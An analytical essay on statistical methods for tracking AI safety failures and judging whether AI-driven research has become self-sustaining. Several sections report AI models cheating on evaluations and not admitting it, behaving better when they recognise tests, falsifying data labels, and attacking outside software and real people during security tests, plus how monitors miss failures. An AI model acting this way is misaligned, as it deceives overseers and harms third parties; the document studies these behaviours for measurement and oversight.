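A model that passes n trials in a row may still fail sometimes. If its failure rate is p, the chance of n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures per million uses at that rate |
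|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, before releasing the model in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with it. OpenAI's monitor flagged no failures at the highest severity level, which gives an upper bound of 0.0055% on the rate of such failures, or 55 per million tasks. This bound applies only to similar tasks and to failures that the monitor would detect. It also assumes that the trials are independent, and 1,000 rewordings of the same ten prompts provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

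### Comparing two small samples

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to break into, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Safety News* relays a report that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May 2026, up from 3 of 10 in an earlier round.

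This doubling alone does not establish a change, because chance could easily have produced it. If the success rate was the same in both rounds, all 167,960 ways of distributing the nine successes among the 20 attempts are equally likely. The first round has three successes or fewer in 31,060 of them and six or more in another 31,060, so Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 62,120/167,960, or 0.37. The second round would have needed nine successes instead of six to bring the p-value below 5%. AISI would need nearly 50 attempts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

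Small samples are enough to detect an extreme difference. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that on a harder AISI network called Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, the p-value for its difference from GPT-6 Astra would be 0.013. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The p-value also doesn't account for problems in the test. A setup error started the Astra models further inside the network than AISI intended, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was there to respond.

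### Control charts

A team that measures the same failure rate every week can use a control chart for proportions. It plots each result between two limits, usually three standard errors above and below the normal rate:

limits = p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 fresh conversations a week and a normal rate of 2%, the limits are 0.7% and 3.3%. Weekly results of 2.1%, 1.6%, 2.4% and 2.9% would pass, but 3.5% would set off an alarm. With only 250 conversations a week, the upper limit would rise to 4.7%.

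The chart works badly when the failure rate is near zero. At a normal rate of 0.1%, four failures in a week are enough to trigger an alarm, and chance alone produces that many about once a year. The usual calculation for three standard errors gives one such false alarm in 14 years. The lower limit is negative, so the chart can never signal an improvement.

For very rare events, it is better to chart the time between them. If incidents occur independently and T is the average gap, the next one comes within t days with probability

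1 − e^(−t/T)

If T is 60 days, a gap of five days or less would occur 8% of the time, so a single short gap is weak evidence that incidents have become more frequent. Three successive gaps would total 26 days or less only 1% of the time, so 26 days is a reasonable alarm threshold for that total.

| Gap before the incident, in days | Chance of a gap this short | Last three gaps together, in days |
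|---|---|---|
| 48 | 55% | |
| 95 | 79% | |
| 71 | 69% | 214 |
| 12 | 18% | 178 |
| 8 | 12% | 91 |
| 5 | 8% | 25 |

The last incident sets off the alarm, although no single gap between incidents was unusual. If incidents became three times as frequent, each new one would have only about a 15% chance of setting off the alarm. CUSUM can catch smaller changes by pooling more of the gaps. If usage is growing, the team should measure the gaps in conversations instead of days, because doubling the number of conversations per day would halve the average gap in days even if the model is no worse.

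### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users then send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the small test to forecast the worst failures at a larger scale. They rely on the fact that a query which has produced only harmless answers may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. They call this the elicitation probability, p. The method has four steps:

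1. Estimate p for each query in the test. For one specific harmful sentence, researchers can calculate p from the probabilities that the model gives to each word, which reveals values far too small to find by sampling answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
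4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the probability to expect from the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern. It implies that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

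| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst one | Probability that it produces a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100, measured | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000, measured | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000, forecast | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000, forecast | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000, forecast | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A test that drew one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harmful answers. But a user who sent the worst query out of 100,000, and sent it 100 times, would have an 81% chance of getting at least one.

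Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores, instead of the ten highest, did so in 72%. They also varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In that test, the method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

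Using only ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to luck. In the example above, if the worst of the 1,000 queries had a probability of 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 2.6%. Jones and colleagues also tested the method only on simulated deployments up to a thousand times larger than the initial test, but a forecast for the billions of queries in real use has to extend the line much further.

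The most serious limitation is that the test queries must come from the same source as the later ones, but real users find new uses for a model, and attackers switch approaches when one fails. A developer can reduce this problem by repeating the forecast on recent traffic. Jones and colleagues also suggest using the highest elicitation probability as a running indicator, because it can rise before the first failure, while a count of failures stays at zero until then.

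### Two models, opposite results

OpenAI's system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own tests and on one by an outside group, Apollo Research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a further comparison, which AISI published later in September. AISI gave the models hard security challenges in a simulation, switched off the filters that normally block attacks, and counted how often the models attacked outside software projects unrelated to the task.

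| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe flags in replayed coding tasks | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 |
| OpenAI: attacks on a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Apollo Research: false data labels in a research task | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |
| AISI: completed attacks on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer than Sol in the first three rows and much more dangerous in the last. Chance is very unlikely to explain the conflict. If both models had the same underlying rate of severe flags, a gap as large as 73 to 34 would occur about twice in 10,000 comparisons. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the main set in AISI's test as 90 scenarios with five runs each. Runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, but even if all five always ended the same way, leaving 90 independent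 results per model, the gap in AISI's test would be more than four standard errors.

The tests measure different behaviours, and AISI's figure also depends on the model's skill. If two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but one succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the other in nearly all of them, their rates of completed attacks will be 6% and almost 30%. Reporting attempts and completions separately would show whether the newer model attempts attacks more often or only succeeds more often when it does.

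The wording of the task affects the measured attack rate even more than the choice of model. According to OpenAI, Astra carried out attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when AISI's instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Later that month, AISI published a rate of 29.2% for the same model. The 12% and 29.2% figures are not comparable, and plotting them as a trend would make the model's attack rate appear to more than double.

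The 6.3% and 29.2% rates are better evidence of a real difference, because AISI compared the models in the same evaluation. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, completed no attacks, so the rate has risen across three models, but three points are too few to distinguish a trend from a break. AISI also designed the evaluation after recent models had attacked real software projects, so it tests for the way those models fail, and an older model with different weaknesses would appear safe.

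Choosing test cases from an old model's failures creates the opposite bias. Suppose two models each fail at random on 1% of prompts, and a team builds a test from 100 prompts on which the old one failed. The new model will fail on about one of them and seem 100 times safer. Rerunning the old model on the test removes this effect if its failures were random, but not if they came from weaknesses that only the old model has. OpenAI built some of its safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

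OpenAI's replayed tasks avoid much of this problem, because both models continue the same conversations with the same tools. The comparison still depends on the monitor that flags failures. If it wrongly flags one harmless task in 5,000, about 11 of Astra's 34 flags are false, and the true improvement is larger than it seems. If it misses a larger share of Astra's failures than of Sol's, the true improvement is smaller than it seems. This could plausibly happen, because OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. But it would explain the whole drop only if the share of failures the monitor catches were less than half as large for Astra as for Sol. The flag counts also can't be added to the series from earlier system cards, because OpenAI now tracks 11 categories instead of 6.

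Some safety indicators show no clear trend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often models cheated in AISI's cyber tests, for example by attacking the test's infrastructure or looking up answers online. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability. It also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so their self-reports would be a poor indicator.

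### When models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Its measured failure rate can then fall even though its behaviour outside the test hasn't changed. If a is the share of test runs that the model recognises, g its failure rate in those runs and f its failure rate in the others, then

measured failure rate = a × g + (1 − a) × f

Suppose the model fails 10% of the time when it classifies the situation as real and 1% of the time when it classifies it as a test.

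| Share of test runs recognised | Measured failure rate | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

Evaluation awareness can rise quickly during training. In an experimental OpenAI training run reported in September 2025, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Even if each figure came from only 100 answers, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times, so the rise in this run is real. Two figures aren't enough to tell whether it was steady or sudden. In the example above, the rise would lower the measured failure rate from 9.8% to 8.1%, so it could be mistaken for a modest safety improvement but not for a halving of the failure rate.

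A model's rate of test awareness in one evaluation is a poor guide to its rate in another. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

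OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained the drop in severe flags by excluding every task in which either model had shown it. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is good evidence against stated awareness as the explanation, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness inside Mythos Preview, and also tested the model while suppressing the internal patterns associated with it.

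Awareness can also raise a failure rate, because a model may act carelessly if it thinks nobody can be hurt. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were simulated, the 29.2% figure would overstate the danger in real use. But models can wrongly conclude that targets are simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines a case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 called the real people it was attacking "personas".

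### Counting incidents

That case began with a test that AISI was running on the open internet in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all within a single evaluation. The count for July could therefore be 1, 10 or 19, depending on whether one counts evaluations, runs or actions. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

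Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference. The test assumes that runs are independent, but these weren't, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The evidence for a difference between the two models is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests.

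Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. OpenAI explains that AISI classed Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and weren't necessary for the task. A broader definition can include events in which nothing went wrong. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records Astra's launch without reporting any harm from it.

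The number of incidents found also depends on who is looking for them. AISI discovered its incident because general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, and AISI began to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside systems during other tests, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed cases on the same day as AISI. The cluster of disclosures in July and August may reflect more misbehaviour, more searching or both.

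A rough formula separates these causes:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose ten incidents occur every quarter. If companies detect 20% of them and disclose half of those, the public hears of one. If a scandal then leads companies to detect 60% and disclose 90% of those, the public hears of five or six. A legal duty to report would cause a similar jump on the day it took effect. The 2026 counts show that such incidents happen, but they can't establish a trend or a break in their frequency.

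Incidents should be charted by the date they happened, with the date of disclosure recorded separately. Otherwise an audit of old tests looks like a wave of new failures. Even with this dating, the chart will show too few incidents in the latest months, because some have not yet been disclosed. If half of all incidents take more than three months to be disclosed, the most recent quarter will at first show fewer than half of its eventual total.

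### What a usable series would hold fixed

To detect a change in the model, a safety team has to keep everything else the same or measure the effect of any other changes.

- The instructions and the mix of tasks should stay the same. New tasks can replace old ones if they come from the same source and, as with capability benchmarks, at least one old model takes both versions.
- The tools, safeguards, reasoning setting and computing budget should also stay the same. AISI has found that raising the budget alone changes what agents can do.
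- The definition of a failure and the monitor that applies it need to be constant. When the monitor improves, the team should run it again on stored transcripts from old models. People should also check a random sample of unflagged runs, to estimate how many failures the monitor misses.
- The team should fix the number of trials in advance, or stop when the estimate is precise enough. Stopping at the first failure inflates the rate. With a true rate of 1%, estimates of one failure divided by the number of trials would average 4.7%.

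Each result should include the number of failures, the number of trials and the share of runs in which the model showed awareness that it was being tested. It should also include how severe the failures were. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, but warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. If failures become half as common but five times as harmful, the failure rate improves while the expected harm grows to two and a half times what it was.

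## Judging whether AI-driven research has become self-sustaining

Test scores and failure rates can show that AI systems are changing, but a tipping point also requires feedback. Only one proposed AI tipping point, self-sustaining AI research, has a feedback model that data could test. AI systems help with the R&D that produces new AI systems, and better systems can help more. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up even when companies hire no more people and buy no more chips. If it is weaker, AI still speeds up research, but the extra speed fades unless companies keep adding resources.

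### Why the critical value is 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, described the strength of the loop with a single number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency doubles when the same result takes half as much computing. If A is software efficiency and Q is all the research effort so far, then

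A = Q^r

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the effort per month, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. To double A, Q has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from a total that is 2^(1/r) times as large, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. The AI researchers now work twice as fast, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

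times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24 months | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3 months | 3.3 years |

If r is below 1, the remaining problems get harder faster than the number of AI researchers grows. If r is above 1, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, about nine years for r = 1.2.

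No real system can grow to infinity by a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to reach than economic models suggest, and that modellers have neglected the time each round of AI improving AI takes. In a middle case, progress is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity on any date. This would happen if every generation of AI took six months to build and successive generations improved efficiency 2-fold, then 3-fold, then 4-fold, and so on.

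### How bottlenecks raise the critical value

Research effort may not double when software efficiency does, because people still do part of the work and experiments need chips. If effort grows only by a factor of 2^f, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − f) times as long as the last, so r has to exceed 1/f for doublings to get faster. Suppose a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by 0.6%, because the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. Then f is 0.6 and r has to exceed 1.67. If r were 1.2, each doubling would take 18% longer than the last.

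The bottleneck can also become more limiting as progress continues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of a process until another part limits the whole. If two steps each use half of the computing and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold, and it could at most double however efficient the second step became.

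Revenue could still make progress self-sustaining when the research loop alone is too weak, because better models earn more money to pay for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this effect to work more slowly. They also warn that AI progress may accelerate only on tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, while AI's broader usefulness grows at the old pace.

### Estimates of r

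Davidson and Thomas Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 in a later model, with 1.2 in the middle. If every value in that range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the probability that r exceeds 1 would be 58%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the same quantity from growth rates. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their rates:

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in effort)

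They assume that both triple every year, which puts r exactly at the critical value of 1. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth, which give very different values of r.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r, if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, frontier models) | 0.8 |
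| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 |

Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the progress that growth in computing doesn't explain. The resulting estimate also includes the effects of better training data and anything else they failed to measure. The first two rows raise another problem. If efficiency grows faster in large models, some of the measured gains may depend on ever larger training runs and would disappear if the runs stopped growing.

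Research effort is also hard to measure, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. The estimates of r also come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, so r might be different for AI researchers.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much research effort rises as models improve. In simplified notation, their condition for self-sustaining progress is

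r × u × c > 1

where u is the proportional rise in research effort per point on the ECI, and c is the number of points that models gain when software efficiency grows 2.72-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). From the historical relationship between the ECI and training compute, they take c to be 6.5. Doubling software efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, research effort would have to double over those 4.5 points, so each point would have to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

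They put the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, so the estimate is ln(4)/16, or 0.087. This makes the strength of the loop, r × u × c, 0.56. At that strength, if all other inputs stopped growing, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last.

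Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The figure also refers to Mythos Preview, which scores higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own index, so the gain per point is probably smaller. Reaching the threshold over 16 points would have required about a twelvefold productivity gain.

However, the 9% is an average, and the condition depends on the effect of the next point. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last 4 doubled it again. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last 4 points would have added 17%, which is above the threshold.

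Some evidence suggests that the effect is growing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Spending shows how much researchers use AI, but not how much it improves their results.

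Cunningham and colleagues also propose calculating u from spending:

u = γ × share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers

γ measures how much a one-point ECI improvement in AI researchers is worth compared with running more copies of them. Older data suggest that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies. If companies spent 10% of their R&D budget on AI researchers, each point would add only 1.5–3% to research effort, and the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. Even if γ were 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their R&D budget on AI researchers to reach the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows what share they actually spend.

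The futurist Ramez Naam also puts the gap at 5 to 10 times. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion: AI can automate only short stretches of research, returns are diminishing, faster progress would need exponentially more money and chips, and progress shows no sign yet of having accelerated.

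The last reason is the weakest. Both the ECI and TasteVal, a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, show signs of acceleration, and Anthropic has estimated that its own pace has risen to 1.7 times its earlier level. Naam's broader conclusion could still be right, because acceleration doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. But it is very uncertain how far the loop is from that point. Staff reports suggest that it has to become about 1.8 times as strong, while a 10% spending share suggests 5 to 10 times. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

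### Faster progress can still fade

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a dramatic acceleration. Suppose r is 0.8, software efficiency has been doubling every 12 months, and AI agents suddenly increase research effort tenfold. The next three doublings take 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 months. Each doubling is slower than the last, but the first 14 all take less than 12 months, and together they last about five and a half years. A self-sustaining loop with r = 1.2 and no such jump would start with doublings of 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, so for years it would look far less explosive than the loop that is certain to fade.

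*Unbundling the intelligence explosion* cites a similar result from a more detailed model. With r at 0.7 and no growth in computing power, full automation of AI R&D still produced 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year. People who must prepare for rapid change may therefore care more about the size of the first jump than about whether r exceeds 1.

Inconsistent use of the term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states that this has not happened yet. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, argues that Anthropic has largely met its own definition if its pace really is twice that of 2024–2025. But a doubled pace could come from more chips or better human ideas.

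Steady progress doesn't rule out strong feedback either. Anthropic reasons correctly that AI cannot have caused an acceleration if the company's overall progress has not accelerated, but AI could still be doing a growing share of the work. If human-led progress slows from 15 points a year to 10 because the remaining problems are harder, and AI adds 5 points, the total would stay at 15 with no break in the trend, even though the feedback loop was strengthening.

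### Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos Preview bend

Anthropic faced this question in April 2026, when its capability trend bent upwards with Mythos Preview. Its system card gives four reasons for concluding that AI assistance had not doubled the company's pace:

1. Anthropic traced the identifiable gains to advances by human researchers, who said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time.
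2. The trend looks backward. It reflects work that earlier models could have helped with, and the effect of Mythos Preview on its successors was not yet visible.
3. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimates that this less than doubles the pace of progress, partly because promising ideas still have to be tested on large numbers of chips.
4. Several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution turned out to be exaggerated. The contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed, or the model had carried out a human's plan.

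Only the first reason directly addresses what caused the bend. The third and fourth are about Mythos Preview, which came too late to have caused most of the bend, although they suggest that earlier, weaker models contributed less. Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it is least able to support publicly, because the research details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

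Interviews also have limits. Researchers may not notice how much an AI model helped refine an idea, and a purely human idea can reach a finished model sooner if AI writes the code to test it.

### From productivity to progress

The third reason depends on how much faster research goes when researchers become more productive. As a simple approximation, suppose that

speed-up in progress = (productivity gain)^a

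where a would be 1 if productivity were the only limit. Anthropic estimates that doubling its progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold. That implies a value of about 0.19 for a. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that a fourfold gain would speed up progress about 1.75-fold, which puts a at 0.40.

| | a | Speed-up from a 4-fold productivity gain | Productivity gain needed to double progress |
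|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3-fold | 40-fold |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.75-fold | 5.6-fold |

Greenblatt and Anthropic agree that a fourfold gain less than doubles the pace of progress, but they disagree about how close it comes. One more modest improvement in the models would be enough by Greenblatt's figures, while a doubling is still a long way off by Anthropic's. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot tell which is right.

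The fourfold figure is weak because it comes from an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and co-authors at METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much less capable than today's, so the trial provides little evidence about the size of the current gain, but it shows how misleading self-reports can be. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

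METR has since studied Anthropic's progress using non-public data. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its earlier pace. If the guess refers to that figure, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. AI would then be speeding up progress about 1.6-fold, which is closer to Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview than to Anthropic's, although Anthropic now has newer models.

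This makes it harder to argue that AI contributes little. It doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's account of April, because AI's contribution may have grown since then. A 1.6-fold speed-up also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since staff and computing have kept growing.

### What TasteVal does to forecasts

TasteVal could help measure the feedback loop in AI-driven research because it tests whether models choose good experiments, a skill that gets more research out of a limited supply of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. It allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which AI has taken over all the coding and better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's boost to research faster than the last.

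The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for the model imply that taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the 8 points with the 4.6 they measured from GPT-5.2 onwards and ran 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
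| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that

- taste improves as fast per ECI point in frontier research, which uses huge numbers of chips in parallel, as in eight tasks that each use one chip
- the trend since December 2025 continues
- skills that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve equally fast
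- Kokotajlo's settings of 16 August 2026 are right about everything else.

The result also depends on the 4.6-point estimate, which is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original value of about 8, so the data don't clearly contradict his settings even though the headline probability rises by 37 percentage points. Progress may also slow once better results require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found no structurally new component in any of them.

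They also tried TasteVal's trend in the condition that Cunningham and colleagues propose. A doubling every 4.6 points means that each ECI point makes experiments about 15% more productive, so the estimate of u gains a second term:

u = γ × AI researchers' share of spending + 0.15 × experiments' share

This assumes that AI directs every experiment and that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. With r = 1, u still has to exceed 0.154. The table shows how large γ would have to be.

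| Human researchers | AI researchers | Experiments | γ needed (estimates: 0.15–0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.17 |
| 33% | 47% | 20% | 0.27 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.31 |

A fully automated company would meet the condition for most values of γ. If a third of spending still went to people, the company would meet it only if γ were high and experiments used little compute. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The second row would also require a γ of about 0.45 at 8.8 points per doubling, the slow end of TasteVal's interval. TasteVal therefore strengthens the case that a fully automated company could sustain its own acceleration, but not that any company does so today.

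### What to measure before output shows it

If the loop became self-sustaining, the capability trend might not show it for years. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, doubling about every 7.6 months, and r reaches 1.2 with full automation. Each doubling then takes only 11% less time than the last. Progress would take about 23 months to become 1.5 times as fast, and analysts would need more time to distinguish the speedup from noise. They could detect the change sooner by measuring the loop itself.

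To estimate the return to research, r, companies could train models to the same test score every year with their latest methods and record how much computing it takes. They would have to repeat this at several model sizes, in case efficiency gains depend on scale. They would also have to publish R&D spending and the growth of staff, experiments and AI agents.

**The effect of better models on research, u.** A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same chips and deadlines, and compare the results. If the models are 3 ECI points apart, the teams with the newer one would achieve about 1.3 times as much if each point adds 9%, and about 1.6 times as much if the loop is at the threshold. If projects typically vary by a factor of about 2.2, distinguishing these cases with 80% power takes about 250 projects in each group. With models 10 points apart, about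 22 per group would be enough, but the result would be an average over those 10 points, which could hide a recent rise in u.

To measure how much chips and people limit progress, companies could randomly vary how many researchers and chips each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking managers how much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Suppose the answers are 1.2, 1.3 and 2 times as much as now. If neither input limited the other, doubling both would give about 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56 times as much. The higher answer of 2 would mean that adding AI researchers without adding chips would soon lead to a shortage of chips.

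Companies could record the time from when AI helps find an improvement to when the next model, built with that improvement, starts doing research. If training and safety testing take six months, faster research during that period cannot speed up later research through a better model until the new one is ready.

Companies could track r × u × c every quarter and report it with its margin of error. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 would give warning before the value passed 1, but only if the margin of error were small enough to tell those values apart. The margin is currently too large, since estimates of r alone range from 0.4 to 2.1.

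## Setting a threshold when the data show none

Most AI indicators rise smoothly with no known critical value, but companies and governments still have to decide when to add safeguards. They therefore have to set a threshold based on the consequences of acting too early or too late.

### Starting from costs

A precaution is worth taking when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

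p × H × e > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, H is its size, e is the share of the harm that the precaution prevents, and C is the cost of the precaution. If the precaution prevents all of the harm, e is 1 and the rule is to act when pH exceeds C.

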